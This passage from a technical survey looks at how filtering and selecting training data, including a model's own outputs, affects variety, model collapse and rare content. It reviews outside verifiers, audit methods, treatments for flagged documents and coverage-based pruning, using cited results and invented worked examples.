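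Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that selection can remove this protection. In their model, each round keeps the generated samples that score best for closeness to a fixed target. One of their motivating cases is a hospital that can't pool its records with others and checks synthetic patients against its own small collection. Even if all the old data stays in the training set, the model's average moves to the target and its variance goes to zero. The variance falls at least as fast as a power law, in proportion to

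t^(−ψ)

where t is the number of rounds and ψ is a positive number that depends on how strongly the selection narrows each batch.

In the heights example, the variance shrinks much more slowly when all earlier data stays in the pool. If the filter keeps the most probable 80%, round t multiplies the variance by 1 − 0.56/(t + 1), which leaves about 40% of it after five rounds, 8% after 100 and 2% after 1,000. When each new batch replaces the old data, only 1.6% is left after five rounds. Keeping the old data doesn't stop the decline, because every new batch is narrower than the pool it came from and the original heights make up a smaller and smaller part of the pool.

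This kind of selection can be the same thing as an uncertainty filter. For a normal distribution with one variable, the loss is

loss = (x − mean)² / (2 × variance) + constant

so the outputs closest to the mean are exactly those with the lowest loss. If the target is the model's own mean, the two rules keep the same samples. They differ if the target is somewhere else. With a mean of 170 cm and a target of 185 cm, selection by distance prefers a height of 180 cm to one of 170 cm, although 170 cm is the most probable value under the model. That is more like filtering with a separate reference model, such as one trained only on Wikipedia, which would pull the outputs towards its own idea of ordinary text.

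The theorem applies less directly to language, because its proof assumes that the score has a single peak near the model's starting point, whereas text has many separate topics and styles. A filter that keeps some examples of each topic and style might preserve the differences between them while reducing the variety within each. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on old data alone, but it can't be used to predict how many rounds a language model would take to lose its variety.

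### What an outside check adds

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how many correct answers a model misses when it selects from its own outputs. They trained a transformer to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task where a computer can check every answer. With 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct to within 1% for 60.4% of the matrices. The candidate with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one the model was least uncertain about, was correct for only 19.2%, slightly below the 20.2% the model achieved with a single attempt.

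For tasks with two possible labels, they also prove how good a check has to be. In the limit of unlimited data, training on filtered outputs succeeds if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

breakdown point = 1 / (1 + r)

where r is the keep rate for wrong labels divided by the keep rate for right ones, the same ratio as in Mohri and colleagues' formula. At the breakdown point, equal numbers of wrong and right labels survive the filter. With no filter, r is 1 and the limit is 50% wrong labels. A check that keeps 80% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones raises it to 67%. With an r of 2, as in the earlier example of a popular mistake, the limit falls to 33%, so filtering would make things worse.

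A model can sometimes select its own training data better than a stronger model can. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarize many more news articles than it had trained on. Training on the summaries to which Llama-2 gave the lowest perplexity produced a better model than the original. Selecting summaries with a stronger Llama-3 model worked about as well as choosing them at random. The self-selected summaries may have been easy to learn from, and the additional articles provided information that the model hadn't written. The experiment covered only one round, so it doesn't show that the gain would continue.

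In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an outside verifier checks a model's outputs in every round. They prove for linear regression that, with enough accepted data in each round, the model converges to what they call the verifier's "knowledge center", the answer that the verifier's standard is centered on. Stricter checking makes the model converge faster, but to the same answer.

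Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 11, and each round halves the distance between the model and that centre. A model that starts at 8 moves to 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and on towards 11. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then rises towards 1. A developer who stopped testing after two rounds would see only the improvement. A model that starts at 10.2, closer to the true value than the verifier's centre is, gets worse from the first round.

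Yi and colleagues found similar early gains in practice. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images. Each time, a separate verifier network, trained on 60,000 real digits, chose the most realistic 10% of images for each digit. The generator's FID, which measures distance from real images, fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The quota for each digit kept the easiest digits from dominating the training set, but the verifier still tended to reject less common ways of writing them. When the verifier was trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or produced worse images.

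This also suggests that if the base model acts as the fixed scorer in Fu and colleagues' method, it can keep later models from drifting away from its own beliefs, but it has no new information to correct its original mistakes.

Outside checks can be too narrow. In mathematics, a filter that checks only final answers keeps a solution that reaches the right answer, 45, even if one of its steps says that 9 × 5 = 50. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) uses software to recompute each step and drops solutions with wrong steps. The paper credits this filtering for accuracy that keeps rising over several rounds.

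Narrow checks can also speed up the loss. Mitchell cites a finding by Guo and colleagues (2024) that filtering with a classifier for acceptable grammar made variety decline faster, because it selected for conventional sentences. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), executing programs to filter them raised the share of valid training examples from 35% to 89%. Yet after five rounds the model retained only 25% of its initial score, compared with 36% when it trained on unfiltered data. With 5% fresh, verified data added, it retained 18%. Simple programs may pass such a check most easily, in which case the filter would have made the training set less varied as well as more valid.

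## How can the losses be measured and reduced?

A filter can catch most of the noise in a dataset and still remove more good text than bad. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 documents, of which 5% are noise and 5% are rare but sound. A perplexity filter flags 80% of the noise, 60% of the rare documents and 2% of the rest. All these numbers are invented:

| Kind of document | Before filtering | Removed by the filter | Removed by random choice | Share before | Share after the filter |
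|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5,000 | 4,000 | 440 | 5% | 1.1% |
| Rare but sound | 5,000 | 3,000 | 440 | 5% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary | 90,000 | 1,800 | 7,920 | 90% | 96.7% |
| Total | 100,000 | 8,800 | 8,800 | 100% | 100% |

Only 45% of the removed documents are noise, and 3,000 are rare documents. Discarding the same number of documents at random would have removed 440 rare ones. A developer working with real data does not know these counts and has to estimate them with an audit.

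### An audit, step by step

An audit of these losses starts with a record of every removed document, including its source, its score, the threshold and the version of the reference model. Developers also need to keep the removed text, though a random sample is enough if storage is limited. The developers of Salamandra, a family of multilingual language models, filtered part of their web data with a perplexity-based score for harmful content. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), they didn't keep the original raw data, so they can't check from their own files what that score removed.

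The next step is to compare keep rates by topic, source and language. In the example, the filter keeps 40% of the rare documents and 98% of the ordinary ones. *AboutMe* compared keep rates in this way for ten filters. It also helps to flag very large removals. *FineWeb2* (2025), which adapts web filters to many languages, flags any method that would remove over 75% of one language's data with a single filter.

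Lost facts should be counted separately from lost documents, because a fact survives if any document that states it survives. If each document has a 40% chance of passing the filter, independently of the others, a fact found in one document has a 40% chance of surviving, a fact found in three has a 78% chance, and a fact found in ten nearly always survives. An average over all facts would hide the loss of facts that appear in only one document.

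The share of pages a filter keeps from each topic and format shows only part of what the filter does. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections, and measured how two quality classifiers changed the mix. The researchers then matched each classifier's mix but chose pages at random within each combination of topic and format. This reproduced 84% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's average benchmark gain but only 35% of the DCLM classifier's, so most of the DCLM gain came from choosing among pages of the same topic and format.

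Clusters can stand in for labels that nobody has. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, represented each training example by a list of numbers from a language model's last layer and grouped similar examples together. They then compared each cluster's share of the data before and after selection:

divergence = ½ × KL(P ‖ M) + ½ × KL(Q ‖ M)

P is the clusters' shares before selection, Q is their shares after it, and M is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the shares match and can't exceed log 2, or 0.69. If the clusters matched the three kinds of document in the example, the divergence would be only 0.010, even though selection removed 60% of the rare documents. It would also count the removal of noise as a loss of coverage. Each cluster's keep rate is more informative than the divergence.

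The next step is to read a sample of the removed documents. A random 200 of the 8,800 would contain about 91 noise documents and give an estimate of the noise share to within about 7 percentage points. Reading them at two minutes each would take under seven hours, but the readers have to know the dialect or the field. *Reading the News* (2026), which prepared Swedish newspaper articles for training, adjusted its filters after manual checks of flagged articles. It also checked articles with extreme values, such as very many line breaks, and found new kinds of junk.

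The next step is to train a matched random baseline, which can contradict a developer's expectations. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a filter that scored worked reasoning examples by their structure and kept the best 15,607 of 62,562. The researchers had predicted it would beat random selection by more than 2 points. The model trained on the selected examples scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for a random 15,607 and 69.5 for the full set. An earlier comparison of their dataset versions had suggested that smaller sets were better, but those sets came from different collections.

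A developer should vary both the random subset and the training run before trusting a difference of half a point in benchmark scores. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that, for a model with 3.3 billion parameters, scores had a standard deviation of 0.45 points across three random subsets, but only 0.09 across three training runs on the same subset. For a smaller model, the standard deviation was 0.26 across subsets and 0.41 across training runs.

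Developers can measure the losses by testing the model on the kinds of material that the filter removed. They need to set test documents aside before filtering and report results for each kind separately, because an overall average can hide a loss. If accuracy on the 5% of a test that covers rare material falls from 60% to 40% while accuracy on the rest rises by 1.5 points, the average still rises by about 0.4 points.

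Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on models with 1.1 billion parameters in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*. Each selection method kept 40% of a web dataset. The DCLM quality classifier gave the best average on seven language tasks, 50.2%, against 48.9% for pages chosen for variety and 47.7% for random pages. On programming text, pages chosen for variety did best, with a loss of 2.56 bits per byte, against 2.67 for the classifier and 2.73 for random pages. Because the classifier still beat random selection on code, it missed a possible gain but didn't make performance worse, although Ma and colleagues describe the result as a collapse caused by quality filtering.

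### What to do with flagged documents

Deletion is one of several options, and the same invented dataset can be used to compare them:

| Treatment of the 8,800 flagged documents | Noise share | Rare share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all | 1.1% | 2.2% | Loses most rare documents |
| Keep a random tenth | 1.5% | 2.5% | Brings back some noise |
| Train at a quarter of the normal weight | 2.1% | 2.9% | Spends computation on noise |
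| Add them halfway through training | 3.1% | 3.7% | Ends training on the original noise |
| Delete only if a second model agrees | 1.9% | 4.3% | Needs a second scoring run |
| Set a separate threshold for the rare group | 1.1% | 4.8% | Needs a way to recognize the group |
| Have people check each one | 1.0% | 5.2% | About 290 hours of reading |

The shares for postponed documents count how often the model sees them. The second model is assumed to agree on 80% of the flagged noise, 30% of the flagged rare documents and half of the other flagged documents. The separate threshold removes 10% of the rare group.

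Keeping a random tenth of the flagged documents, giving them lower weights, or postponing them until later in training all bring back noise and rare documents in the same proportion as the filter removed them. A second model, a separate threshold for each group, and human review add information that the original uncertainty score lacks.

**Setting thresholds within groups**, like setting class quotas, prevents a group's high scores from determining how much of it is kept. In *Organize the Web*, choosing the best pages separately within each topic and format raised the average benchmark score from 54.2 to 56.2 with FineWeb-Edu and from 55.1 to 56.1 with the DCLM classifier. The researchers had also tuned the mix of topics and formats to two of the nine benchmarks, so the separate thresholds don't account for all of the improvement.

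Groups can also be too small. *HERMES* (Qiao, Min and colleagues, 2026) divided a web dataset into ever finer clusters and compared taking the best 30% of each cluster with sampling evenly from the clusters. With about 65,000 clusters, the first rule gave an average accuracy 2.5 percentage points higher than the second. With about 130,000, the difference vanished. The typical cluster had shrunk from 2,271 documents to 429, which may leave too few good ones to choose from. Each result comes from only one training run, however. A group threshold also preserves noise in a group that is mostly noise.

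**A random share of the flagged data.** Ayed and Hayou combine random keeping with inverse-probability weights. If r is the keep rate and α is the part of the kept data chosen by score, each randomly kept example gets the weight

weight = (1 − αr) / [(1 − α) × r]

With α at 0.9, the weight is 11 when half the data is kept and 91 when a tenth is kept. The larger weight also magnifies any noise. In the paper's test with a simple classifier, where the score favoured hard examples, this method generally needed a third to a half as much data as random pruning to reach the same error, but random pruning did better when only a tenth of the data was kept.

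**Lower weights.** Developers already weight documents by quality score, repeating the better ones more often. *Olmo 3* (2025) drops the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and repeats the best of the rest up to seven times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate repeat rate for each of twenty quality tiers. It points out that the scores must then rank documents reliably over the whole range, whereas a single cut only requires them to separate good from bad.

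Texts that the filter would remove can instead be postponed until later in training. This suits a reference model that is still learning, because a text that is hard to predict early on may become easier to predict later. However, postponement saves little computation, and it leaves the noisy texts until the end of training, so no later training can correct their effects.

In labelled data, correcting a noisy example's label makes the example useful. Raw text has no label to correct, so people can only decide whether to restore a document. They can reduce the work by checking documents near the threshold first, but then they may miss rare documents with extreme scores.

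A second model helps only if its gaps differ from the first model's. If it also flagged 90% of 3,000 rare documents that the first model flagged, 2,700 would still be lost. *Speculative Coreset Selection for Task-Specific Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) used two models differently. A small model scored all the examples, and the large model to be trained checked ten from each score range to decide how many to take from that range. On a Kazakh–English translation dataset cut to 10% of its size, this check raised Gemma-7b's Rouge-L score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 54.0 to 55.9. With a small model from an unrelated family, the score was 54.8. A small model from the target model's family may therefore be better at scoring usefulness, but it is also more likely to share the target's gaps. Reducible holdout loss also compares two models, but it gives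 rare and mislabelled examples similar scores.

### Coverage-centric selection

*Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examines why keeping the hardest examples fails when little data remains. On CIFAR-10, training on the 10% of images that a network forgot most often gave 34.0% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for a random 10%.

Their explanation is coverage, meaning how close the kept images come to the images the model will meet. They measure it as

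coverage distance = average distance from a test image to the nearest kept image

where the distance is between a trained network's internal representations of the images. Suppose 90 images lie at 0 on a number line and ten hard ones at 10. Keeping only hard images leaves an average distance of 9, while keeping one image from each place brings it down to 0. Easy images tend to lie in dense regions, so a small set of hard images can leave those regions empty. With 70% of CIFAR-10 kept, the coverage distance was about the same for the most forgotten images (0.492) and random ones (0.496). With 10% kept, it was 0.631 and 0.589.

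A theorem supports the link. If a share p of the data lies within a distance r of the kept examples, then

average loss on all the training data ≤ r × constant + a term that shrinks as the dataset grows

The constant depends on how quickly the loss and the label probabilities can change between nearby inputs. The proof assumes that the model has zero loss on its training examples. The guarantee holds only with a probability below p, so it means little for a subset that covers a small part of the data.

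The selection method works like this:

1. Rank the examples by difficulty and drop a fixed share of the hardest.
2. Divide the remaining range of scores into strata of equal width. Zheng and colleagues used 50.
3. Take the stratum with the fewest examples, and give it an equal share of the places still available.
4. Fill those places at random from that stratum. If it has too few examples, keep them all and leave the spare places for the others.
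5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every stratum has had its turn.

Suppose the task is to keep 100 of 1,000 examples, the first step drops the hardest 100, and there are three strata:

| Difficulty | Examples | Hardest first | Random, on average | Coverage-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Hard | 20 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Medium | 180 | 0 | 18 | 40 |
| Easy | 700 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

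At 90% pruning, which is a keep rate of 10%, the main version of the method beat random choice by 7.04 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 5 on ImageNet. That version measures difficulty by the network's average margin during training. Zheng and colleagues used forgetting counts instead to test the two parts of the method separately:

| Selection on CIFAR-10 | 70% kept | 30% kept | 10% kept |
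|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.3% | 90.9% | 79.0% |
| Most forgotten | 95.4% | 90.6% | 34.0% |
| Strata only | 95.2% | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| Dropping the hardest only | 91.5% | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| Both | 95.4% | 93.0% | 85.7% |

At the lowest keep rate, spreading the choice over the strata beat random choice only when the method also discarded the hardest images. The best share to discard there, found by searching over several values, was 30% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100. Coverage-centric selection therefore corrects a rule that keeps too many hard examples, but it doesn't protect rare ones. The coverage distance is an average over test images, so a small group of unusual images hardly affects it.

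### D² pruning and noisy data

Two equally difficult examples may be otherwise unrelated, so *D² Pruning* (Maharana, Yadav and Bansal, 2023) also accounts for similarity by linking each example to its nearest neighbours. An example's score rises with the difficulty of its neighbours, and closer neighbours count more. The method repeatedly picks the highest-scoring example and then lowers its neighbours' scores, so that the subset doesn't fill with near-copies.

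D² pruning reached 70.5% accuracy when 30% of CIFAR-100 was kept, compared with 68.9% for coverage-centric selection and 65.3% for random choice. Coverage-centric selection did better when 10% of ImageNet was kept, reaching 57.3% compared with 55.6% for D² pruning. D² pruning reached 90.3% when 10% of a small set of film reviews was kept, compared with 81.3% for random choice, but it only matched random choice on a harder language task.

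Sampling from the whole range of scores worked poorly on noisy web data. Maharana and colleagues compared selection methods on DataComp, a collection of web images with captions, using a score for how well each caption matched its image. Without filtering, the average over 38 tasks was 13.2%. Keeping the best matches raised it to 16.0% and D² pruning to 17.0%, but coverage-centric selection reached only 13.8% because it sampled from all scores and so included mismatched captions.

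### Tests on language-model data

In fine-tuning, coverage-centric selection has had a small advantage over random choice. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on three language models. With 10% of the translation data kept, coverage-centric selection beat random choice by 0.4 to 1.5 points, while D² pruning trailed it by 2.3 to 4.8. Coverage-centric selection took 9 to 15 hours on that dataset, mostly because it required first training the large model to obtain the scores.

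Pandia and colleagues tested five difficulty scores, including high perplexity, on two models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random selection was often the best method, and its subsets diverged least from the full data. Across methods and keep rates, higher divergence correlated with lower accuracy. Part of that correlation may reflect subset size, because smaller subsets tend both to diverge more and to train worse models.

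They then tried selecting for coverage alone, with as many clusters as places and one random example from each cluster. On the three question sets this did about as well as random choice. It helped more on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a fine-tuning mixture that spans many subjects. These are the results with 25% kept:

| Selection from Tülu 3 | General knowledge (MMLU) | Reasoning (BBH) | Programming (HumanEval) |
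|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 62.2% | 48.5% | 45.9% |
| Highest perplexity | 61.7% | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Random | 61.7% | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| One from each cluster | 62.6% | 48.4% | 40.2% |

A developer who tested only general knowledge and reasoning would have missed the damage to programming. Clustering also wasn't consistently better than random selection, which scored higher on programming (36.5% to 31.8%) when 5% of the data was kept. Picking the most difficult example from each cluster was no better than picking a random one. By contrast, *The Harder The Better* (2025) reports that on the Alpaca instruction data, selecting about 5% by explicit criteria clearly beat selecting 5% at random.

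For pretraining, the gains from coverage have been small. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, sampling evenly across dense and sparse regions of the data scored within 0.4 points of random choice on average. Their own method did better, by 0.5 points with half the data kept and 1.3 with 40%. It favours documents that point in directions few of the chosen documents share:

score = Σ (document's component in direction i)² / (share of direction i + λ)

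where λ is a tiny constant. A direction that accounts for 1% of the chosen data counts about 50 times as much as one that accounts for 50%. Junk is unusual too, so a score like this needs clean input, and Ma and colleagues had already removed duplicates and obvious junk with fixed rules.

*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) found that selecting for variety alone sharply lowered quality scores, while selecting for quality alone chose many similar documents. Combining the two looks more promising. *CuraWeb* (2026), a web dataset selected for quality, low redundancy and variety, raised average benchmark performance by 1.8% for models with 3 billion parameters, with the largest gains in knowledge and reasoning.
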